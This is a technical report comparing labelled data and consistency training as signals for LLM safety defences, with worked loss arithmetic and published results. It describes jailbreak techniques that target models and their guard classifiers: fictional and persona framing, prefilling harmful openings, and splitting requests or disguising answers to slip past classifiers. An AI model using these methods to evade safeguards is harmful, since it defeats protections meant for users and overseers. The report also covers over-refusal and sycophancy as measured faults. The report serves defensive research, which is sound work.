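# Training Signals for Safety Defences: Labelled Harmful Prompts or the Aligned Model Itself

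## What a training signal is

Developers train large language models to help with most requests and refuse some, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. Researchers call a model with this training aligned. An aligned model refuses fairly reliably when a user asks for something harmful in plain words, but much less reliably when the user surrounds the request with other text, such as a fictional scene or a persona for the model to adopt. A request disguised this way is a jailbreak, and safety defences are meant to make jailbreaks fail. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) divides defences into those that sit around the model, such as guard classifiers (separate models that mark prompts or answers as harmful), and those that change the model itself, mostly through further training.

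Any defence that involves training needs a training signal, which is the information the training procedure uses to measure how far an output is from the desired one. People, or models following rules that people wrote, can provide this signal by labelling prompts and answers as harmful or harmless. Alternatively, the developer can take a model that already behaves well on plain requests and use its behaviour as the target. This model, called the reference model, is usually a frozen copy of the aligned model, meaning that its weights stay fixed while another copy is trained.

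### One request, put plainly and in a frame

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that this report uses throughout. In the plain version, called the clean prompt, a user asks for a phishing script, a text that would trick people into giving away personal information. In the framed version, called the wrapped prompt, the user asks for a film scene in which a scammer does this to a victim, with realistic dialogue. An aligned model typically refuses the clean prompt but may well write the scene, although a scammer could use the output of either.

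Whoever pairs the two prompts has already decided that the screenwriting frame is irrelevant. That decision is debatable, since some screenwriters do need such scenes. The same pairing also covers milder faults. A user who adds "I think the answer is B" to a factual question has also wrapped a clean prompt, and a model that then switches to B is being sycophantic.

Not every frame weakens a model. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested three well-known persona templates on six models, with five attempts per request. On Vicuna, an older open model, the templates succeeded for 95 to 100% of harmful requests, compared with 58% when the same requests were put plainly. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the templates succeeded for 0 or 1% of requests, compared with 7% and 5% respectively for the plain versions. Luo and Han suspect that newer safety training covers these particular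 personas.

### What a developer has to choose

To train the fault away, a developer must decide which prompts to train on, which output counts as right for each prompt, and how to score the model's deviation from that output. Two published procedures show how these decisions fit together.

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) built WildJailbreak, a labelled dataset of 262,000 pairs of requests and responses. They had GPT-4 write 50,050 plainly harmful requests in 13 risk categories, and GPT-3.5 write a refusal for each. They then turned the requests into jailbreaks, using two to seven tactics collected from real chat logs in each, and paired every jailbreak with the refusal for its plain version. Roughly half of the dataset consists of harmless requests with helpful answers.

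In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took harmful requests from HarmBench and wrapped each in several jailbreaks. They then had the model they were about to train answer the clean prompt, and used that answer as the training target for the wrapped one. This method, called consistency training, is the main way of using an aligned model as its own teacher. They kept only the cases in which the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

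Both procedures pair a jailbreak with a refusal that a model wrote for the plain request, and both can use the same prompts and the same formula for scoring deviation. They differ mainly in why the refusal counts as the right output. In WildJailbreak, it is right because GPT-4 wrote the request under the heading "harmful". The same words would have received a helpful answer if GPT-4 had written them under "harmless". For Irpan and colleagues, the refusal is right because the aligned model itself refuses that request when nothing is added to sway it.

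Irpan and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare their method with earlier defences. They list labelled data as the source of supervision for circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal processing of harmful material. For their own method, they list the model's outputs or internal activations on paired prompts. They rightly call the method only "largely" self-supervised, because people still choose the clean prompts, design the wrappers and build the filter that removes cases where the model's answer to the clean prompt was bad.

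### Two ways of scoring a deviation

Suppose a model can only refuse a request or comply with it. (A real model writes its answer one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and training adds up the loss over tokens, but the formulas are the same.) In this example, which uses invented numbers, the aligned model refuses the clean phishing request with probability 0.95. The model being trained, which researchers call the student, refuses the film-scene version with probability 0.20.

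Write p for the target distribution over outcomes and q for the student's. The cross-entropy loss is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) ln q(y),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. A label puts all of its probability on one outcome. If the label is "refuse", then p(refuse) = 1, the other term vanishes, and the loss is −ln 0.20 = 1.61. It reaches zero only when the student refuses every time.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

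KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)].

When the aligned model is the reference, the target is its pair of probabilities, 0.95 and 0.05. The divergence from reference to student is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.80) = 1.34, and it is zero when the student's probabilities equal the reference's. The table shows how both quantities change as the student improves.

| Student's probability of refusing | Loss against the label "refuse" | KL divergence from the reference |
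|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

As the student learns to refuse, the two signals mostly push in the same direction with similar force. Once it refuses more often than the reference does, the label still rewards extra refusals, but the KL divergence starts to rise. If the reference's occasional compliance is a mistake, the student learns that mistake too. But the KL signal doesn't require anyone to state that refusing is right. Had the request been harmless, the reference would presumably have complied, and the same formula would have pulled the student towards complying.

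Cross-entropy and KL divergence can each be used with either labels or a reference model. Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus the target's entropy, which the student can't change. A label has zero entropy, so the two are equal for a label. The reference in the example has an entropy of 0.20, which makes the cross-entropy 1.54, but a student that minimises it still ends up at 0.95.

Irpan and colleagues use cross-entropy in the version of their method that trains on answers, where the student learns to reproduce answers sampled from the aligned model. Without a filter, about one sampled answer in twenty would be a compliance, and the average loss in the example would be 1.54. Their filter removes those answers, so every remaining target is a refusal and the loss returns to 1.61, the same as with a label. In this simplified example, a filtered answer is indistinguishable from a label. In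 practice, the two still differ in the wording of the refusal, which comes from the model itself, and in how the developer arrived at the verdict.

The order of the two distributions also matters. Han and colleagues use the reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p), which they estimate from the student's current answers. In the example, the student complies 80% of the time, and each compliance scores ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77. The other 20% are refusals, which score ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. The average is 1.91. The reverse divergence penalises the student for what it tends to write, whereas the forward divergence measures how badly the student covers the reference's answers.

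### Both signals at once

Many systems combine labels with a reference model. The familiar case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Mazeika and colleagues list among the common methods of safety training. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to give any answer a score r. That is the labelled part. The developer then trains the language model to make

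average r − β · KL(student‖reference)

as large as possible, where the reference is a frozen copy from before this stage and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the student from drifting into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

The reference plays a different role here than in consistency training because it receives the same prompt as the student, wrapper included. If the frozen copy also refuses the film-scene request with probability 0.20, the penalty pulls the student back towards 0.20, and only the human comparisons push it towards refusing. At the optimum, the student's odds of refusing are the reference's odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the extra reward for refusing rather than complying. Raising the probability of refusal from 0.20 to 0.95 means raising the odds from 1 to 4 up to 19 to 1, a factor of 76, so Δ has to be about 4.3 times β.

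### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. Mazeika and colleagues define it for N test prompts as (1/N) Σ c, where a classifier c gives 1 if the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour and 0 otherwise.

The definition leaves several choices open. Luo and Han distinguish the average success rate over repeated attempts from the share of requests for which at least one attempt, or at least one variant of the attack, succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of working, the average rate is 10%, but the rate for "any of ten attempts" is 65%. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the number of tokens they let a model generate could change the rate by up to 30% when answers were judged by the simple text matching used in earlier work.

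*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must measure its quantity validly. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition at any sample size. The paper finds mismatches of this kind in well-cited jailbreak studies.

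Validity depends largely on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, re-ran an attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic, whose inventors had claimed 43% success against GPT-4, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. Their own grader therefore scores answers from 0 to 1, giving a refusal zero and any other answer the average of its ratings for how specific and how convincing it is. They checked several graders against human ratings of 1,361 answers. Searching the text for refusal phrases overrated the attacks by 0.48 on that scale, while the StrongREJECT grader overrated them by 0.01. Irpan and colleagues count only whether the model refused, while Han and colleagues use the StrongREJECT template, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

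A model can also achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything, so evaluations need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as well. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *XSTest* that Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as where to buy a can of coke. Training data can cause over-refusal. When Jiang and colleagues trained a model on only the harmful half of WildJailbreak, jailbreaks succeeded 0.2% of the time, but the model refused 54.4% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. Adding the harmless half produced a better model overall, raising jailbreak success to 1.7% but cutting these refusals to 1.6%.

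Test prompts can mislead as well. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *ClearHarm*, point out that many harmful requests are dual-use: take out one incriminating word and the request becomes acceptable, while the answer is still useful to an attacker. An attack that rephrases heavily will then look stronger than it is. Five test sets recur in this literature:

- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, 400 of them in text and 110 involving images.
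- ClearHarm has 179 requests, all about weapons or malicious code, which its makers consider harmful in any context.
- WildJailbreak keeps back 2,000 harmful jailbreaks and 250 harmless lookalikes for testing.
- StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, together with the grader described above.
- XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

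HarmBench also supplies training prompts. Irpan and colleagues trained on it and measured attack success on ClearHarm and a second outside collection. Han and colleagues drew 100 requests from HarmBench for training and a separate 100 for testing. Theirs is probably the easier test, since both samples come from the same seven categories.

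## Labelling harm: human annotators and written rules

The main argument for labels is that a student model copies its reference model's mistakes. If a developer's aligned model helps users set up illegal betting sites, the developer must use another source to decide which requests the student should refuse.

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), the security company Sangfor describes a guard classifier that it runs for clients. Sangfor's staff wrote most of the guard's roughly 200,000 training records to the clients' requirements. While monitoring live traffic between April and June 2026, the company found three categories of harmful content that the guard did not yet cover: misinformation about territorial sovereignty, misinformation about physical harm, and help with gambling. What a chatbot may say about a disputed border depends on the country and the client, so developers can't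 determine it from an aligned model's current answers.

Supporters of labels also value them because people can read and argue about them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe guards that the AI company Anthropic trains from written rules. They argue that anyone who reads the rules can see what the guard is meant to block, and that a developer can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new data. The labelled data can also train more than one kind of safeguard. However, somebody has to commit to a definition of harm. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, admit that other people may prefer different categories, though a published list at least lets critics object to specific choices.

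### WildGuard, from harm categories to a trained guard

WildGuard, a guard classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, classifies whether a user's prompt is harmful, whether the model's response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The refusal label helps identify over-refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a correct answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless, so a classifier that detects only harm can't tell them apart.

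Rao and colleagues chose 13 categories of harm under four headings: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. They then collected prompts, most of them written by language models, including harmless ones that sound dangerous or concern sensitive subjects. The team used the WildTeaming method, described above, to rewrite both harmful and harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks. They also took 1,888 prompts from logs of real conversations and 9,491 from older datasets that annotators had written. The training set has 86,759 items, of which about 87% are synthetic.

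For many of the synthetic prompts, the team asked a range of models both to refuse and to comply, to give the classifier both kinds of response to the same request. An early version of the classifier tended to mislabel answers that comply but add caveats or warnings, so the team had GPT-4 write more of them.

GPT-4 also did much of the annotation. It assigned all three labels to the exchanges that other models had written, and the team recategorised any item whose labels did not match the intended ones. OpenAI's moderation tool labelled the prompts from real conversations. People then checked a sample of 500 items. Their majority vote agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for prompt harm, 95% for refusal and 82% for response harm. Three people also annotated each of the 1,725 exchanges that the team used to build the test set.

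The phrase "human-annotated" can mislead. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a newer guard trained on WildGuard's data, uses it for WildGuard's training labels, but machines produced most of those labels. People chose the categories, wrote the instructions and annotated the test set.

Finally, the team fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, to read a prompt and a response and give all three verdicts. They tested the fine-tuned model as a filter around Tulu-2, an open chat model with little resistance to jailbreaks, and compared it with a copy of Tulu-2 that had learned refusals from WildJailbreak.

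| Defence | Attack success rate on 2,000 harmful jailbreaks | Refusals of 250 harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard as a filter | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Refusal training on WildJailbreak | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Both | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The two uses of labels work about equally well here, and better together. But the test favoured both, because the same WildTeaming method produced the training and test jailbreaks. Luo and Han tested 15 defences, including WildGuard, against a wider set of attacks and concluded that no single defence is best everywhere.

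The mix of training prompts also matters. When Rao and colleagues left out the jailbreak-style prompts, WildGuard's F1 score on such prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1. (F1 combines the share of harmful items that a classifier catches with the share of flagged items that are actually harmful.) Prompts from real conversations made up only 2% of the data, but leaving them out lowered F1 by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a test set drawn from such conversations, evidently because synthetic prompts miss something about how people write.

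Because the data is public, other researchers could audit it. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts and found that all 10,651 refusals among them were labelled "unharmful". Each of those labels may well be correct, but together they let a classifier treat the wording of a refusal as proof that a response is safe, without checking the rest of it.

The audit found nearly the same pattern in a second dataset. For guards trained on either dataset, the effect of refusal wording exceeded a control measure by at least 10.29 percentage points. For guards derived from the Aegis 2.0 dataset, the gap was at most 1.38 points. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that do more than refuse, for example by explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative. The comparison gives future dataset makers a specific problem to fix, though it doesn't prove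 that the labels caused the difference, since the guards differ in other ways.

### Guard classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Newer guards follow similar steps, with more data and more machine annotation. GLiGuard keeps WildGuard's labels and adds two more kinds. GPT-4.1 chose one of 14 harm categories for every item labelled unsafe, and one of 11 jailbreak strategies for every unsafe prompt. Safe prompts automatically received the jailbreak label "benign". This saves annotation, but a harmful prompt wrongly labelled safe in WildGuard's 2024 data also gets the wrong jailbreak label in GLiGuard's 2026 data.

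Other developers have built far larger datasets. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on testing the safety of reasoning models, lists 1.19 million training samples for Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, and 2.80 million for YuFeng-XGuard, released in 2026. It describes Qwen3Guard's data as in-house and YuFeng-XGuard's as partly in-house. For Meta's Llama Guard 4, it lists in-house data but no sample count. Outsiders can't audit in-house data as they audited WildGuard's, so the argument that labels are open to inspection applies only to developers who publish them.

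Human checks of labels can be small. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two students reviewed 128 items from a guard dataset. One agreed with every label, and the other disagreed with only one. Even perfect agreement on 128 items is compatible with an error rate of about 2%. Agreeing with a label already on the screen is also probably easier than assigning one from scratch.

The choice of labels affects the finished guard. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduces a guard called LR-GUARD, with three versions trained from the same base model, each on a different labelled dataset. The table gives their F1 scores for unsafe prompts.

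| Training labels | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuard's data | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuard's data | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version scores highest on the test set that matches its own training labels, beating the runner-up by 6 to 13 points. Part of this gap must come from differences in the prompts and part from differences in what each dataset counts as unsafe, but the table doesn't show how much comes from each. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) avoids ranking its own small classifiers against several well-known guards because the guards use different categories of harm.

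### Training a model to refuse

A guard leaves the chat model as it is. The most direct way to use labels on the chat model itself is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. For a harmful prompt x, the given answer is a refusal r, and the loss is

−Σ ln π(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁),

where π is the model's probability for each token of the refusal, given the prompt and the refusal so far. This is the cross-entropy loss from the earlier example, added up over tokens. The Tulu-2 model in the table above learned to refuse in this way.

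In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training of this kind mostly changes how an answer begins. When they gave harmful requests to Llama 2's chat model, 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then forced the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", and the share of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than a few opening words.

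The arithmetic shows why this is a problem. Write h for a harmful answer and h₁ for its first token. Then

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(rest of h | x, h₁).

If training pushes the first factor down to 0.001 and leaves the second at 1, the harmful answer has a probability of only 0.001, and the model looks safe in an ordinary test. But if an attacker can supply the first token, as some interfaces allow, the probability goes back to 1. When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version of Llama 2 went on to give a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases after five tokens and in 57.0% after forty.

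They trace the weakness to the training data. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal, so the model never learns from supervised fine-tuning how to recover from a harmful opening. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach this either, because it scores answers that the model itself produces, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise.

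### Refusals partway through an answer

Developers can write training examples that are missing from their data. Qi and colleagues built 256 triplets, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They cut off each harmful answer after k tokens and trained the model to continue with the refusal. The resulting text switches from harmful instructions to a refusal partway through, which no annotator would naturally write.

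Their full objective has two parts:

0.2 × average[−ln π(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × average[−ln π(y′ | x′)].

In half of the safety examples k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second part covers harmless instructions x′, with target answers y′ from the chat model before this training. The labels therefore determine where the model should refuse, and its own earlier answers keep its behaviour on harmless instructions from changing.

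The effect was large for such a small dataset. When a response began with forty harmful tokens, attack success fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Success also fell for attacks that the training examples did not imitate. For an attack that uses an automated search to find a string of characters to add to the request, it fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one test set and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. For an attack that varies the model's sampling settings, it fell from 54.9% to 11.3% and from 84.3% to 1.0%. Usefulness barely changed, with the win rate against an older model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

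The longest harmful opening in the test had 40 tokens, well within the 100 used in training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens further into an answer. Fine-tuning the model on harmful examples can still undo the protection, though less completely than before in several of the paper's tests.

Later work suggests that artificial examples of this kind aren't the only way to get the same depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but presents the pairs in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers.

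*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looks for a signal that the aligned model already contains. Partway through an answer, the method inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the model's internal state at that point. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly this state differed from the one for a harmless answer. If that holds generally, a model partway through a harmful answer already has the information it needs to stop, and examples like those of Qi and colleagues mainly teach it to use that information to refuse.

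### Circuit breakers

The methods so far train the model on which words to write. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead use labels to change the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads and writes text. Their idea is that a model writing harmful instructions has to pass through similar internal states whatever the attack, so if training makes those states unusable, the developer needs examples of harmful output but not of every attack that might produce it.

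The method uses two sets of text. Zou and colleagues had an uncensored model write the first, a set of harmful material, and then removed anything too similar to HarmBench's test requests. The second contains ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, examples of correct refusals. Each text's only label is the set it belongs to.

Training starts from two identical copies of the aligned model and freezes one of them. Let a be the frozen original's representation of a text and b the representation in the copy under training. For harmful text, the loss is

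L_harmful = max(0, cos(a, b)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. For harmless text, it is the distance between them:

L_harmless = ‖a − b‖.

In an invented example of the first loss, the original's representation is (1, 0). The copy starts with the same representation, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training turns the copy's representation to (0.6, 0.8), the loss falls to 0.6. At (0, 1) the two representations are at right angles and the loss is zero. Turning the copy's representation further, to (−1, 0), doesn't lower the loss, because the formula replaces negative cosines with zero. The training thus pushes harmful representations away from where they were but doesn't specify where they should go, so the resulting text may be a refusal or gibberish.

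The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_harmful + α(t/2T) · L_harmless.

The constant α sets the overall strength. At the first step nearly all the weight is on disrupting harmful text, and by the last step the two parts count equally. Both parts use the frozen original as a reference. Training moves the copy's representations away from the original's on harmful text and towards them on harmless text. Only the label determines the direction, so a mislabelled text would train the copy the wrong way.

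An aligned model given a harmful request followed by a harmful answer may already be in an internal state associated with refusing, and disrupting that state would damage its ability to refuse. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some of the harmful examples and kept only the answers.

They trained Llama 3 8B for 150 steps, which took about 20 minutes on one processor. The attack success rate, averaged over plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. It fell from 84.9% to 3.3% for attacks that supply a harmful opening. Scores on general ability tests dropped by less than 1%. Training also made the model refuse more harmless real-world requests, raising the share from 2.2% to 6.2%.

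Versions trained on a single category of harm protected best against that category. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. So the method still depends on labelled examples of roughly the right harms, even though it needs no examples of particular attacks.

Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later reached 100% attack success by directly adjusting the numbers that represent the input. This casts doubt on the original robustness claims, but the attack requires more access than an ordinary user has. Zou and colleagues had tested this type of attack and reported a 9.6% success rate. They had also limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

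### Written rules as a source of labels

In the methods above, people or models sort individual texts into harmful and harmless. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start a step earlier, with a list of rules that Sharma and colleagues call a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Like the harmless half of WildJailbreak, the harmless list is meant to prevent over-refusal.

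The rules become training data in several stages:

1. A helpful-only model, which has had no training to refuse, writes requests that cover the categories on both lists, and then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second model removes cases where the first one refused by accident.
3. Software and models translate the examples, paraphrase them and wrap them in known jailbreaks. Because the meaning stays the same, so does the label.
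4. A helpful-only model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
5. The team adds harmless text from other sources, so that the classifiers see what normal use looks like.

No person has to label each example because, as in WildJailbreak, the label comes from the heading under which a model generated the text. If the model misapplies a rule, it can mislabel thousands of examples, but the developer can correct them by rewriting one line. Anthropic published the constitutions but withheld some other details of the method for security reasons.

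Sharma and colleagues train two classifiers on this data. One reads the user's input. The other reads the model's output as it appears and can stop it partway through, so it has to judge an answer before the answer is complete. Its loss is

λ · L_text + Σ BCE(y, p(harmful | first n tokens)),

where the sum runs over every length n up to the full answer. BCE is the cross-entropy loss for a yes-or-no label, y is the label for the whole answer, and L_text keeps the classifier good at predicting ordinary text, with weight λ. Every opening portion of a harmful answer thus carries the label "harmful", including a first sentence that contains nothing objectionable.

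Sharma and colleagues report results for two systems, which should be considered separately. The first was a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, an estimated 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would work on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

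None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. Many of the better reports scored well because participants exploited the grading, for instance by asking a vaguer, more innocent question that still earned marks.

Sharma and colleagues compared the layers of defence on a sample of these attacks. The attack success rate was about 16% against a helpful-only model and about 14% against the normal aligned one. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. The first two rates are low because many participants had made their questions milder to get past the classifiers. Still, the aligned model's training to refuse made very little difference against attacks that skilled people had developed,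 which is strong evidence for adding a standard from outside the model.

The second, more practical system used a smaller model for the classifiers, a longer list of harmless categories and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. In an automated test on 5,681 jailbreak attempts, built with techniques that were not used to augment its training data, the protected model blocked 95%, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and compute use rose by 23.7%. People did not attack this system in a comparable programme, so the thousands of hours of red-teaming are evidence only for the prototype.

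### The second generation of Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on attempts to break systems that had realistic refusal rates. Attackers found two general ways round the earlier design. They could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it across innocent-looking text, or get a harmful answer past the output classifier by having the model disguise it. The new design therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt.

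To save computing, the team then screened exchanges with a classifier that needs little computation and sent only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a harm score from the protected model's internal representations. The probe adds almost no computation because the model produces those representations anyway. When the score is high, a separate classifier also judges the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

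Cunningham and colleagues also had to deal with coarse labels, which applied to whole answers rather than individual tokens. Suppose two answers share the same harmless opening, but only one turns harmful. The opening is then labelled "harmful" once and "harmless" once, and an ordinary loss is lowest when the probe assigns it a probability of 0.5. The team instead gave most of the weight in the loss to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful, so that a harmless opening has little effect on the loss and the loss heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

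They measured robustness by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
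| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is very large, but the other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper. Their rebuilt version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and two of the new systems had lower rates than the final one.

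The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack with one high-risk vulnerability, the lowest rate of the four. Such small counts can mislead, though. If it were exactly as vulnerable per attempt as the two-stage system without a probe, the attackers would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none almost half the time. Even at the earlier design's rate, one or none would have turned up about 12% of the time. (Both figures assume that discoveries are independent, which is a simplification.)

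Once the team had set the earlier design to refuse very little ordinary traffic, attackers found four universal jailbreaks by the half-detail standard, which they reported took 27 hours on average. The 2025 tests used different questions and models, but the prototype's success in them probably owed a good deal to how often it refused. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but experts working outside the programme, with considerable effort and automated tools, found some for the version without the probe.

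## Consistency training: the answer to the plain prompt as the target

The methods above all need a person or a written rule to decide what a model should do with a given text. Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from the fact that an aligned model often already behaves well when the user asks plainly. The developer therefore doesn't have to write a better answer to a jailbreak. Training only has to make the model answer the jailbreak as it would answer the same request asked plainly.

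The method therefore can't give the model a good behaviour it lacks. Irpan and colleagues claim only that it extends existing good behaviour to more kinds of prompt.

### Two ways for training answers to go stale

The obvious alternative is supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of jailbreaks paired with suitable answers. Irpan and colleagues accept that this works, but they see two problems with using the same set for long.

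One problem with a fixed dataset of refusals is called specification staleness, which occurs when developers change their minds about what a model should refuse and in what tone. Suppose a company decides that its model may explain in general terms how phishing works, or that refusals should be blunter. The old refusals affected by the change now train the model on a policy that the company has dropped. With consistency training, the company changes how the model answers plain prompts and then samples new targets, which follow the new policy automatically.

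The other problem is capability staleness. If an older, weaker model wrote the answers, a student that learns to reproduce them may become worse at unrelated tasks. The refusals in WildJailbreak, for example, came from GPT-3.5.

Both arguments apply to old data, but labelled data need not be old. Anthropic can edit a line of its constitution and generate a new training set, and a team with labelled prompts could have its current model write the refusals. Consistency training removes the separate step of specifying the right answer for each prompt. The company in the example still needs separate training to get its new phishing policy into the model's answers to plain prompts, and that training usually requires labels too.

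### How BCT began

The version of consistency training that works on answers is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* for a problem unrelated to jailbreaks. Models that reason step by step often argue for whatever answer the prompt hints at, without mentioning the hint. When asked about the effects of an oil spill, GPT-3.5 reasoned that spills usually reduce the supply of nutrients. When the user suggested a different option, it argued that oil breaks down and increases the supply.

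Both arguments are coherent, so a human grader who doesn't know the answer might reward either. Comparing them is easier than judging them, because a model that argues both ways depending on a hint is responding to the hint. Chua and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 answer questions without hints, then added a hint towards a random option to each question and fine-tuned the model to give its original reasoning anyway. They used random options so that some hints would be right and the model would learn to ignore hints rather than contradict them. They didn't check whether the original answers were correct.

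They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt hinted at it. On new tasks with the kind of hint used in training, BCT reduced this figure by 86%, from 23 to 3 percentage points. Some of the reduction came from further training on the model's own answers, since a control model fine-tuned on the same kind of answers, but without hints in the prompts, reached 16 points. For eight other kinds of bias, the average fell from 43 to 27 points with BCT and to 38 in the control.

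BCT needs a prompt without the unwanted influence, and for some influences no such prompt exists. For example, BCT hardly changed the model's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the list (51 points before, 49 after). Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. They also point out that nobody can write a clean version of such a question, since the options have to come in some order.

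### BCT for jailbreaks, step by step

Jailbreaks usually do have a clean version, namely the harmful request on its own. Some of the wrappers that Irpan and colleagues use ask for role-play, some add text before or after the request, and some bury it in a long list of harmless ones. Applied to the phishing example, the procedure outlined earlier runs as follows:

1. The model answers both prompts, which yields a refusal of the plain request and a finished film scene.
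2. The filter keeps this pair. If the model had already refused to write the scene, the pair would have had little to teach. If it had written the phishing script on plain request, the pair would have taught the wrong lesson. The filter removes both cases.
3. Fine-tuning, in a single pass through the data, trains the model to respond to the screenwriter with the refusal.

The loss is

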